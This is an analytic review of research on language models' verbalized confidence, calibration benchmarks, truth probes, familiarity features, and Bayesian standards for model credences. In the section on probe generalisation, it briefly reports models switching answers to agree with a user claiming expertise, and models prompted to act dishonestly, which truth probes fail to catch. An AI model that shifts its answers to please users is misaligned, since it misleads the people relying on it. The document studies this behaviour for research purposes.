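Larger models do much better on easy questions. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, September 2026) tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 99 TriviaQA questions. The models were right 90.9% and 91.9% of the time, with calibration errors of 0.029 and 0.048 and Brier scores of 0.042 and 0.049. If they had stated their average accuracy after every answer, their Brier scores would have been worse, at 0.083 and 0.074, so the stated confidence helped to separate right answers from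 wrong ones.

The sample is small, with only nine errors from one model and eight from the other. The researchers also corrected the marking by rereading only the answers their program had marked wrong. This raised accuracy by several points, but any wrong answers the program had accepted still counted as correct.

DeepSeek's stated confidence still depended on the prompt. When the researchers asked in a separate message for the probability that the same answer was true, its average confidence was 0.776, well below its accuracy. They then reworded that message, once by asking for the chance that the answer was wrong and subtracting the reply from 1. The rewordings changed confidence by 0.04 to 0.08 on average and moved 4% to 9% of answers across a threshold of 0.8. Someone who verified only the answers below that threshold would check a different set depending on the wording.

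*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test. It gave 15 models 200 unpublished four-option questions, divided equally among spatial reasoning, mathematics, recall of exact words from famous texts, and facts that no model could know. A recall question might ask for the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel, and any corpus containing the book would include the answer. One unknowable question asked for the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The last column of the table gives the Brier score that each participant would have had if it had stated its average accuracy as its confidence on every question.

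| Participant | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |
| Human volunteer with internet access | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |

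Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview matched the volunteer, who had one minute per question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored better with a constant confidence of 55%. Its stated confidence was mostly either about 25% or above 80%, and it was severely overconfident about the words of famous texts. Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for random guessing with a constant confidence of 25%.

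The mixture of questions inflates the scores of models that can tell unknowable questions from mathematical ones, even if they can't tell which of the words they recall are right.

On harder tasks, some of the newest models are still overconfident. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), which tested models as question-answering agents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with a stated confidence of 90% or more. Its average confidence in those answers was 98.5%, but only 82.9% of them were right. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) asked models to name the author of a text. Claude Opus 5.5 stated an average confidence of 14.9% and was right 16.9% of the time. Gemini 4 Argon's average confidence was 22.3%, and it was right 14.8% of the time. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's average confidence was 43%, and it was right 5% of the time.

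Neither task isolates recall, since naming an author depends heavily on inference from style. But a question about an obscure birthday is like these tasks in that a model will usually get it wrong. Good calibration on trivia that a model answers correctly nine times in ten is therefore weak evidence about the confidence it would state about the woman in the obituary.

### Agreement with the model's own probabilities

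*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's stated confidence agrees with the probabilities behind its answer. The two might agree even when both are too high. The study covers 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, most with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. On eight tasks with fixed options, each model chose an answer and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The paper compares this rating with the probability of the chosen option, as a share of the total for all the options.

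Across individual questions, the correlation averaged only 0.135, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. It rose to 0.48 when the researchers first averaged both measures for each combination of model, task and prompt. Much of the 0.48 correlation arose because post-trained models tended to have higher values than base models on both measures. Among post-trained models alone, the correlation between the averages was about zero.

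A correlation can be weak because the ratings hardly vary. If a model rates nearly every answer 9, its ratings can't rise and fall with its probabilities. The correlation can also be weak when the probabilities are all close to 1. The result therefore shows that the ratings convey little about the probabilities, but not whether the model could convey more. Models that used a wider range of ratings had higher correlations, though the gaps between their ratings and probabilities also tended to be larger.

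The ratings of post-trained models had an average calibration error of 0.287, compared with 0.191 for base models. The two groups had different prompts, which makes the comparison less reliable. The prompt for base models included two worked examples with middling ratings between 4 and 6, which the models may have copied. The prompt for post-trained models had instructions and a single rating of 2 to illustrate the format.

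Irrelevant remarks also affected the ratings. The researchers opened some prompts by telling the model that its last answer was full of mistakes, others by praising it, and others with nonsense about a conversation with a toaster. All three kinds of remark raised the stated confidence and weakened its correlation with the probabilities. Telling the model to report the probabilities in its final layer made no significant difference.

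Stated confidence can still be useful. Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each question from GPT-4.1 nano. Simple majority voting was right 73.1% of the time, and weighting each vote by its stated confidence raised this to 78.3%.

Only one of the eight tasks tested broad knowledge, and others tested grammar or puns, so 0.135 is not an estimate for recalled facts. For questions with free-form answers, the researchers compared ratings with semantic entropy and found stronger agreement on TriviaQA than on questions about a supplied passage. Disagreement also doesn't show which of the two numbers is wrong. For the models that Tian and colleagues tested, the stated number was often the better guide to accuracy.

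### A second model reads the reasoning

If the stated number doesn't come from the answer's probabilities, it might come from what the model writes before answering. *Read Your Own Mind* tests this with 270 questions and DeepSeek-R1-32B, a reasoning model from 2025. The researchers controlled how long the model reasoned by cutting it off or by adding the word "Wait" to make it continue. On questions of fact, about 200 tokens of reasoning raised accuracy only from 51% to 53%, but the chance that a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 66% to 84%.

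The researchers then gave the reasoning, without the final answer, to GPT-4o mini, which listed the candidate answers in the text and estimated how likely DeepSeek was to settle on each. A wider spread of estimates counted as lower confidence. With about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, this score separated right answers from wrong ones 84.1% of the time, compared with 85.1% for DeepSeek's own stated confidence. The researchers conclude that DeepSeek has no uncertainty it can read off directly, and that its stated number summarises the alternatives it has written down.

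The evidence does not fully support this conclusion. The reader's score and DeepSeek's stated confidence were about equally useful, but their rank correlation was 0.57, so they often differed on which answers were doubtful. DeepSeek was also prompted to keep reassessing its confidence while it reasoned, and in one published example it writes that its confidence is high. A reader could simply use such remarks. The 66% result without reasoning is also above the 50% expected by chance, which suggests that some information about reliability was available before the model wrote anything.

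*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* summarises later, conflicting research in which models computed a confidence estimate automatically while generating an answer, stored it at positions near the answer and retrieved it when asked. The stored signal explained differences in stated confidence that token probabilities did not. If this holds for DeepSeek, its reasoning may have improved an estimate that already existed.

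### Tracing stated confidence to training documents

A model could also learn when to say "0.9" from texts that have nothing to do with the question. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, investigated this with a method called TracVC. They worked mainly with OLMo models, whose training data are public, and used nearly 5,000 questions from five datasets. The method has three steps:

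1. The model answers a question and then, in a second reply, gives the probability that its answer is right.
2. A search program retrieves the ten training documents whose words best match the question and answer, and the ten that best match the request for a probability and the number given. It searches the original training corpus and the post-training data separately, which makes 40 documents per question.
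3. The researchers score how strongly each document influenced the model's reply.

The score uses gradients. A text's gradient lists how the loss on that text would change if each of the model's parameters changed slightly, and training on the text moves the parameters against it. The researchers compared each document's gradient, g(document), with the gradient for the whole exchange of question, answer, request and stated confidence:

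influence = g(document) · g(exchange) / (|g(document)| × |g(exchange)|)

The score is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. A score near 1 means training on the document would change the model in almost the same direction as training on the exchange, and so make the exchange more likely. A score of 0 means the two directions are unrelated. To save computation, the researchers used only the gradients for the parameters that represent tokens as they enter the network.

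In 54.3% of cases, the most influential of the 40 documents for OLMo2-13B was a text from the original corpus that matched the confidence wording. In only 21.1% was it a text from the same corpus that matched the question and answer. Xia and colleagues suggest that the model may imitate expressions of certainty without learning when certainty is justified. For the smaller OLMo2-7B, by contrast, the most influential document was most often a text about the question's subject from that corpus (34.4% of cases).

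However, for OLMo2-13B, the documents about the subject had a higher mean influence than those about confidence, over all ten documents in each group. Counting how often each group ranks first can mislead because a document may come first by a tiny margin. When OLMo2-13B named a prisoner who had escaped from Alcatraz, the top document from the original corpus was a technical description of a speech-recognition score "between 0.0 and 1.0", with an influence of just 0.011.

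Xia and colleagues therefore also compared every document about the subject with every document about confidence. The subject documents won about 44% of comparisons for OLMo2-13B (a win-to-loss ratio of 0.78) and about 59% for OLMo2-7B. By this measure the larger model leans towards texts about confidence, but much less than the figures of 54.3% and 21.1% suggest.

The search method limits these comparisons. It matches words, so it misses documents that report the Alcatraz escape in different terms and finds irrelevant ones that share a name. It counted a text about the V. C. Morris Gift Shop as relevant, presumably because one of the escaped prisoners was named Frank Morris. The researchers also searched the same version of the original corpus for both generations of OLMo, so they would have missed any documents that were new in OLMo 2.

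When Xia and colleagues recalculated the influence scores without the stated number, the ratio for OLMo2-13B changed only from 0.78 to 0.75. They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it may also mean that the score mostly reflects the rest of the exchange, including the researchers' request for a probability. The score would then do little to explain why the model wrote 0.9 instead of 0.6.

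A strong influence from texts about confidence would not show that a model is merely imitating them. People also learn what "90% sure" means from conversations about other subjects, and then use the phrase to report their own doubts. To show mere imitation, a researcher would need evidence that the stated number doesn't depend on how well the model has learned the fact.

### Sincere and calibrated reports

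Developers want models to communicate their uncertainty well, in addition to giving accurate percentages. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, says Claude should be calibrated and transparent about its own confidence. OpenAI's Model Spec, the corresponding document for its models, says to express uncertainty when it should affect what the user does. The Model Spec has also ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer.

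The Model Spec's ranking concerns what happens to the user, and a calibrated number would help her whatever produced it. Transparency about one's own confidence also requires sincerity: the model must state the confidence it actually has. Someone who is 90% sure of a birthday and says so is sincere, but she is badly calibrated if she is right about such dates only half the time.

A model's stated confidence can be calibrated without being the confidence that guides its behaviour. Suppose a model says "3%" after each obscure birthday it gives and is right 3% of the time, but also enters those dates in official forms without a warning and refuses to accept corrections. Its reports are calibrated, but it behaves as though it were nearly certain. The same could be true of a model that had copied a calibrated speaker or been trained with a reward based on the Brier score.

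Calibration tests can't detect the difference because they only compare the model's statements with the truth. Comparing the statements with token probabilities comes closer, but those probabilities also depend on the wording and may not be the model's confidence either. A stronger test would find a state inside the network that represents confidence in the birthday, change it, and check whether the stated number and the model's other behaviour change too.

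## Signs of confidence in the model's internal activity

A language model processes text in successive stages called layers, each of which computes a list of numbers for every token. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 has 32 layers, and each computes 4,096 numbers per token. Researchers who have the model's parameters can record all of them. If the model has a state that represents its confidence in the woman's birthday, researchers may be able to find it in these numbers without relying on what the model writes.

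### How researchers train a truth probe

The usual tool is a truth probe, which estimates from this activity whether a statement is true. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained theirs in three steps:

1. They gave the model statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true and half false.
2. They recorded the list of numbers at the final full stop, by which point the model has processed the whole sentence.
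3. They fitted a weight to each number, so that the probe's output was as close as possible to 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones.

The output for a new statement is

probe output = 1 / (1 + e^−s), where s = w · (h − m)

Here h is the list of numbers for the statement, m is the average list over the training statements, and w is the list of weights. To get s, the probe multiplies each number in h − m by its weight and adds up the results. The weights define a direction, which researchers call a truth direction, in the space of possible activity. The further a statement's activity lies along this direction, the higher the probe's output.

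A probe's score of 0.8 for "She was born on 12 March" means roughly that 80% of the probe's training statements that produced similar activity in the network were true. Fitting the probe to the researchers' labels tends to make it calibrated on statements like those, whether or not the network has any confidence of its own. A forecaster can likewise turn readings from a barometer, which has no credences, into calibrated chances of rain.

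The probe's output also depends on the size of its weights. An output of 0.8 corresponds to s = 1.39. Doubling every weight in the probe would raise s to 2.77 and the output to 0.94, without changing the model or the order in which the probe ranks statements.

### Early probes and negated sentences

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on statements labelled true or false and achieved high accuracy. Collin Burns and colleagues had earlier tried to do this without labels. They searched for a direction in the model's internal activity along which the outputs for a claim and its negation add up to 1, as an agent's credences should. A probe that gave 0.5 to every sentence would also meet this condition, so their method penalised outputs near 0.5.

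Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed that both methods could fail on negated sentences, and later summarised the results in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). Azaria and Mitchell's data included sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" but none like "Paris is not the capital of France". On one set of common facts, adding negated sentences reduced accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had trained on other negated sentences.

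Part of the problem may be which layers researchers probe. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements about cities and tested them on negated ones. Probes in layers 4 to 10 got nearly every comparison backwards, ranking false negated sentences above true ones. This would happen if they detected only whether a city and a country belong together, because "The city of Paris is not in Australia" is true but names a mismatched pair. Probes in the middle layers, with the same training, also worked on negated statements.

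### How well probes generalise

Even in the later layers, probes can do poorly on statements more complex than those they were trained on. Poulis and colleagues tested statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities ranked a true statement above a false one only 57% of the time, compared with 82% for a probe trained on lists of five. Probes trained on one-step arithmetic also did much worse on sums with several steps. These tests used models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that more capable models are more likely to have a consistent truth direction, and that some models have none.

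*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on one kind generally worked well on the others, so a probe trained on facts about the world could also separate correct from incorrect claims about *The Lord of the Rings*, though none of its events happened. The probe may track what is correct in context instead of what is true of the world.

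The same probes were close to chance, at about 55%, in two situations involving dishonesty, one where the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise and one where the prompt told it to pretend to be a dishonest person. The pretence should not have affected a probe that measured the model's confidence in the facts. The expert case is less clear, because an expert's opinion is evidence and might have changed the model's confidence. A single probe trained on all the situations together did well on all of them, so they share some signal, but training on ordinary facts alone doesn't find it.

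### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether an internal representation is like a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires the readings to be mostly right about claims the model should have true beliefs about. If the readings are credences, they should score well under a proper scoring rule. A representation of whether a claim is easy to verify online could also meet this standard, because the true claims in a typical test set are also the verifiable ones. Current probes rank simple true statements above false ones almost perfectly, but ranking is a weaker test than a proper scoring rule. A probe that assigned 0.51 to every true statement and 0.49 to every false one would rank them perfectly but have a Brier score of 0.24, barely better than the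 0.25 from always assigning 0.5.

Herrmann and Levinstein considered asking for reasonable beliefs instead of accurate ones, but reasonableness is much harder to test in a model trained on a large part of the internet. Accuracy and reasonableness can differ for settled claims, because a model that accepted a widely copied misprint would be scored as inaccurate, even though a reader with perfect recall would accept it too. Experiments with invented people could test reasonableness directly, because the researchers write all the documents about them.

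To be coherent, a probe's readings must roughly obey the probability axioms, stay the same when a sentence is reworded, and extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French". But a probe that tracked what most Westerners believe, or what is true in the Sherlock Holmes stories, could also pass the usual tests for coherence. The middle-layer probes in Poulis and colleagues' tests worked on negations and on pairs of facts joined by "and". This is good evidence that the order of the readings is coherent, but it doesn't show that their numerical values are. In the forum post on implanted facts, a probe's average readings for a set of claims and their negations added up to as little as 0.80, rather than 1.

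Uniformity means that one method of reading a model's beliefs works across subjects, so that a probe trained on cities also works on birthdays. Herrmann and Levinstein include this standard partly because researchers want to read a model's beliefs on questions whose answers they don't know. A signal that a name is familiar could be uniform across athletes, films and cities without being a belief about any of them. The best evidence for uniformity is that Ying and colleagues' probes worked across five kinds of truth. But Poulis and colleagues found that when they put "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement, the truth direction was almost perpendicular to the one without the question.

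Use requires the model to rely on the representation when working out what to write, as an agent relies on a belief. Use alone does not make a representation a belief, since a model also uses its representation of whether a noun is plural to choose between "is" and "are". To illustrate belief-like use, Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model advising someone about to go out in the rain. If researchers push its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model should recommend covering one's head with a newspaper instead of taking an umbrella.

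Ying and colleagues tested whether an 8-billion-parameter Llama model uses truth directions by adding them to its activity as it answered questions from a corrected version of SimpleQA. They measured the ratio of the right answer's probability to that of a wrong answer of the same type. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised this ratio by about 5% on average, while the general direction, which best meets the standard of uniformity, lowered it by about 7%. The general direction also covered agreeing with users, which may be why it did not help with factual questions.

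These effects are small, and they do not show that the model relied on a belief about any one claim, because the researchers made the same change for every question. They found that the helpful directions worked mainly by making wrong answers less likely, and had almost no effect when the model had favoured the wrong answer.

### Right answers that the model never gives

A model might represent the right answer internally and still give a wrong one. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measure a model's knowledge of a fact by how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones:

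knowledge = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

They calculate this for outside scores, based on the model's token probabilities, and for internal scores, based on its internal activity. If an internal score ranks answers better than every outside score, they conclude that the model has hidden knowledge.

The study tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers and added the reference answer if it was not among them. The outside scores were the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True). The internal score came from a probe on the model's activity after it had read the question and a proposed answer.

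The probe always did better than the outside scores, with an average relative improvement of 40%. For example, if the best outside score ranked half the pairs correctly, a 40% improvement would mean ranking 70% correctly. The improvement was 57% for Gemma 2 but only 14% for Llama 3. Some of it may arise because the researchers trained the probe on about 2,000 labelled questions of the same four kinds, while the outside scores had no such training.

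In 9% of questions, the model never gave the right answer in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked it above every wrong one. Some of these successes may be luck. If a model keeps giving the same four wrong answers, a random ranking would put the right answer first one time in five. But luck is an unlikely explanation when there are hundreds of different wrong answers. When the researchers used the probe to pick from the sampled answers, accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. It would have been 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the samples.

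A good ranking is not the same as a set of credences, as one example shows. The researchers asked Gemma 2 which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine.

| Proposed answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
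| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, so by Gekhman and colleagues' definition the model has perfect knowledge of the answer. But Volvo Buses is part of Volvo, so a coherent agent would be at least as confident in "Volvo" as in "Volvo Buses", and the probe scores "Volvo" much lower. P(True) is even less coherent, since it gives 0.98 to both Volvo Buses and BMW Group. A probe could also rank 12 March first among all 365 dates whether the model's credence in it was 0.05 or 0.9.

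### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for signs that a model recognises what a question is about. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two details about it right, and as unknown if it got every detail wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders, networks that approximate a model's activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, to find features that were active for one group of names but not the other.

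Some features separated the groups across all four subjects. One that responds to unknown names was active on "Michael Joordan", and one that responds to known names was active on "Michael Jordan". The researchers then strengthened each feature in the assistant version of the 2-billion-parameter model. With the unknown-name feature strengthened, the model declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature made it invent details about a nonexistent player.

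The unknown-name feature also reduced attention to the name in later parts of the network, which interfered with retrieving facts about it. The researchers found the features in the base model, so post-training apparently adapted an existing mechanism to decline questions. However, they had to change the activity by about twice its usual size. Changing random features in the same way had much less effect, but the chosen features also had weaker effects in larger models.

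Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the internal mechanisms of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. Anthropic reports that the model declines to answer by default. The researchers, quoted by VentureBeat, explain that features for familiar subjects suppress this default and let the model answer. If the model recognises a name but knows little about the person, these features may still suppress the default, and the model makes something up. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* describes a test with an invented person, Michael Batkin. The model first declined to answer a question about him, but invented an answer after the researchers added signals of familiarity.

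### Familiarity or credence

Keeling and Street point out that a credence is tied to a particular claim, which a known-name feature is not. A model processes text from left to right, so its activity at a woman's name is the same whether the next words give her birthday as 12 March or 5 June. Strengthening the feature could make the model more likely to name a date without giving it any more information about which date is right.

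Ferrando and colleagues also found a feature that comes closer to measuring doubt. Its strength just before a small Gemma model answered distinguished right answers from wrong ones 73% of the time. It also responded to phrases about unknown causes and undisclosed details in ordinary text. But like P(IK), it concerns the question as a whole and not each possible answer.

Gekhman and colleagues' probe gives each answer its own graded score. However, the model evidently did not use that information to produce the answers it never gave, and the scores for the bus show that such scores can be incoherent. The known-name features, by contrast, clearly affect what the model does but are not tied to a claim. So far, these experiments have found signals of truth and familiarity, but they have not shown that any single state works as a credence.

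Researchers could look for an internal sign of confidence by training a model on invented birthdays that appear once, ten times or a hundred times. They could then check whether a probe's readings rise with the model's accuracy, and whether changing the reading for one person's birthday affects what the model does with that birthday but not with others.

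## How the model differs from an ideal Bayesian agent

Even if researchers found a state that works as a credence in 12 March, that credence might fall short of an ideal Bayesian agent's. People's credences fall short too, and parts of the ideal may be too strict for any finite agent.

### Evidence that never fades

Conditionalization makes an agent certain of whatever it learns. After reading the obituary, the agent has a credence of 1 that the newspaper printed "12 March", because its new credence is its earlier credence in that claim given the claim itself. No later evidence can lower that credence. The agent's credence that the birthday is 12 March is only 99%, since the newspaper may have misprinted the date.

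Hilary Greaves and David Wallace published an argument for conditionalization in 2006. Before reading a newspaper, an agent can compare plans for changing its credences in response to what it might read. Under a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, conditionalizing is the plan with the best expected score. This argument is only about which plan to choose. If the agent forgets an obituary ten years after reading it, its plan is no worse, but it no longer has the information it needs to carry the plan out.

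Models routinely forget information from their training data. In Chang and colleagues' experiment with invented passages, forgetting followed a power law and was slower with larger batches (the groups of texts that a model processes in one training step). Developers choose the batch size for engineering reasons, and it would not affect an ideal agent's credence about someone's birthday.

William Talbott argued in 1991 that a rational person can violate conditionalization by forgetting. Someone eating spaghetti for dinner is certain of it, but knows that he won't remember this dinner in a year. If he eats spaghetti one night in ten, his credence a year later that he ate it on that date should be about 0.1. Conditionalization would require him to remain certain even though he has forgotten the dinner. By the same reasoning, a model that has lost the woman's birthday should spread its probability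 over the dates it can't rule out.

Titelbaum's 2013 book *Quitting Certainties* proposes a rule for updating credences when an agent loses or gains evidence. If an agent has only lost evidence, its present credence given the lost evidence should equal its earlier credence. Suppose a woman was 99% sure that the birthday was 12 March, but has since forgotten it and now has a credence of 0.3% in that date. She satisfies the rule if she would still be 99% sure on the supposition that the obituary printed that date. A researcher could run a similar test on a model by putting the obituary in its prompt. If the probability of 12 March rises from 3% to about 99%, the model has lost the document but can still give such a document appropriate weight as evidence.

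Even a reader who forgets nothing can misread a page, so requiring certainty about evidence may be too strict. Richard Jeffrey's version of conditionalization allows for this by averaging over the possible readings. If a reader is 95% sure that a smudged date is 12 March, and a clearly printed 12 March would make her 99% sure of that birthday, her credence in it should be about 0.95 × 0.99, or 94%. She can revise this if she later finds a cleaner copy.

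### The problem of old evidence

If agents are certain of their evidence, it is hard to explain how a known fact can support a theory. Clark Glymour raised this problem in 1980 with an example from astronomy. Astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the difference, and physicists took this as strong support for his theory. Bayesians usually hold that evidence supports a theory if the credence in the theory is higher given the evidence. But for an agent who is already certain of evidence E,

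credence in H given E = credence in (H and E) / credence in E = credence in H

so the evidence doesn't raise the credence in the theory H at all.

One reply is to ask how confident the agent would have been in the theory without knowing the evidence. Glymour doubted that such questions have definite answers. If nobody had known about Mercury's orbit, the history of physics would have been different, and it is unclear what anyone would have believed about relativity.

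A developer can find the answer for a language model by training it twice, the second time without the obituary, and comparing the probabilities it gives to 12 March. Kandpal and his co-authors did something similar when they retrained a model without about 30% of its corpus. Removing a single document might change the probability less than random variation between training runs does, so the developer would probably have to train many models and compare averages.

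This comparison would measure the obituary's effect on the model, which may differ from how strongly the obituary supports the date. Suppose the corpus contains two copies of the obituary. An ideal agent's credence would stay at 99% if either copy were removed but fall to 0.3% if both were, so testing one copy at a time would make it seem that neither supports the date. Removing one copy would probably lower the model's probability for 12 March, even though the second copy adds no evidence. If the model had forgotten the obituary, removing it would make no difference, even though the obituary establishes the date.

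### Copies and the order of documents

An ideal agent learns nothing about the birthday from a page it knows to be a copy of the obituary, but training makes no such allowance. We can see the difference in a toy model that has one adjustable score for each of the 365 dates and turns the scores into probabilities as a language model does at temperature 1. If we train it on a text that gives 12 March, with a step size of 1, the slope of the loss changes the scores as follows:

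score of 12 March: rises by 1 − p(12 March)

score of each other date: falls by p(that date)

The table compares the toy model with the ideal agent as both read copies of the same obituary.

| Copies read | Ideal agent's credence in 12 March | Toy model's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 99% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 99% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 99% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 99% | 25% |
| 10 | 99% | 78% |

The toy model learns much less than the agent from the first copy, but it keeps learning from the later ones. With enough copies, it would assign the date a probability close to 1, even if the date was a misprint.

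A reader who isn't told which documents are copies should learn something from repetition, because some of the documents might be independent. But this can't justify treating every identically worded copy as fresh evidence. The model's response to repetition makes more sense as text prediction, since a passage that appears often in the corpus is more likely to appear again.

The order of documents can also affect a model's credences, whereas conditionalization gives the same result in any order because it multiplies the same probabilities. Suppose that 12 March and 5 June are the only possible dates, and that two equally reliable sources each give a different one. The ideal agent ends with a credence of 50% in each date. The toy model's credence in 12 March starts at 50%, rises to 73% after the text that gives this date, and falls to 39% after the text that gives 5 June. If the model reads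 the texts in the opposite order, its credence in 12 March ends at 61%, so in both cases it ends with a higher credence in the date it read last. The effect should be weaker in a language model, whose training steps are much smaller, but the influence of a passage near the end of training has less time to fade.

### Credences held in the parameters

To compare a trained model with an ideal agent directly, a researcher needs to know what the agent would conclude from the same corpus. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, made this possible by generating an artificial corpus of 204 million tokens about 100,000 facts. They trained a model with 83 million parameters on it and calculated the credences of a Bayesian agent that counts sentences. For a basic fact, such as where someone studied, the agent's credence that a sentence will name a particular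 university is

(1 + sentences naming that university) / (possible answers + all sentences about where the person studied)

The model could reproduce more than 90% of the facts, but its probabilities still differed from the agent's by about 0.24 on average.

Part of this gap may come from the agent's starting assumptions. If we applied the same formula to birthdays, one obituary would raise the credence in 12 March only to 2/366, or about 0.5%, and ten copies would raise it to 11/375, or about 3%. This agent conditionalizes perfectly, but its credence stays low because it doesn't assume that documents usually agree on one correct date. It also treats every copy as a new observation. A model that gives 12 March a probability of 3% could therefore still be conditionalizing correctly, though 3% is too low for an agent that also judges its sources sensibly.

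The researchers then edited the model by training it briefly on single statements, such as one that gave Grace Stone Coates a new university. In the artificial world, a person's university affects their likely occupation, so the Bayesian agent sometimes also changed its answer about a second fact. In those cases, the edited model always gave the new answer about the first fact, but it gave the agent's answer about the second only 1% of the time.

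Hase and colleagues question why a few training steps on one sentence should produce a rational change of belief. Training on a fixed corpus never requires a model to adjust its other beliefs when it learns a new fact. They acknowledge that a larger model might do better, and that models sometimes learn more from reliable sources. Slocum and colleagues' results are more encouraging, since plausible falsehoods affected related tasks after a much larger model trained on thousands of varied documents.

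Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, tried to improve coherence by training models on their own conclusions. They began with 60 small models, each trained on 100,000 texts in an artificial language whose sentences only rank objects, with meanings equivalent to "a is below b". They measured a model's credence in a sentence by hiding the relation and reading off the probability the model assigned to that relation.

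These models' credences in a sentence and its negation added up to about 1, but some models failed more than 15% of the transitivity tests. A model passed a test if its credence in "a is below c" was at least the product of its credences in "a is below b" and "b is below c". This test is stricter than the probability axioms. If a model has a credence of 0.8 in each premise, it needs a credence of at least 0.64 in the conclusion to pass, but the axioms allow 0.6.

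Each model then wrote texts that started from its strongest beliefs, and trained on these texts mixed with some of the original sentences. Most measures of coherence improved. Next, the researchers introduced a statement that contradicted something all the original texts had agreed on. Models that kept training on their own texts came to accept the statement. Their credences in other claims moved towards their earlier conditional credences given that statement, as conditionalization requires. But their conditional credences changed too, which conditionalization does not allow. Betz and Richardson describe the models as noisy Bayesian agents at most.

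Without the self-written texts, models trained only on the new statement became far less coherent, and in models trained on the statement together with samples of their earlier beliefs, the measures of transitivity violations more than quadrupled. These small models needed further training to learn a new fact without losing coherence. In that training they worked out what followed from the fact, a step that ordinary training on an obituary doesn't include.

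### Sure losses

A well-known argument for coherence treats credences as prices for bets. Suppose a model gives 0.8 to the claim that the woman was born on 12 March and 0.4 to the claim that she was not. It would pay 0.80 for a bet that returns 1 if she was born on that date, and 0.40 for a bet that returns 1 if she was not. It pays 1.20 in total and gets back 1, so it loses 0.20 whatever her birthday is. If its credences added up to 0.8, a bookmaker could make the same profit by buying both bets from the model.

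*Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes to evaluate models with a theorem by Bruno de Finetti, which shows that credences are consistent with the probability axioms if and only if no one can make a Dutch book against them. A Dutch book is a set of bets with a guaranteed loss.

The argument assumes that one agent would accept both prices at the same time. But a researcher usually gets a model's 0.8 and 0.4 from separate prompts, and the two numbers need not express the same state. One prompt might lead the model to imitate a careless writer, or the word "not" might change how it interprets the question. The total of 1.2 would then show that the two measurements conflict, but not that a single state is incoherent. To use the argument, the researcher would need evidence that both numbers come from one state that guides the model's choices.

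*Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) predicts that language models are open to Dutch books, partly because the probabilities of a sentence and its negation can add up to less than 1. But these are probabilities of strings of words, and all possible strings share a total probability of 1. We would therefore expect the two to add up to less than 1 even in a model with coherent credences.

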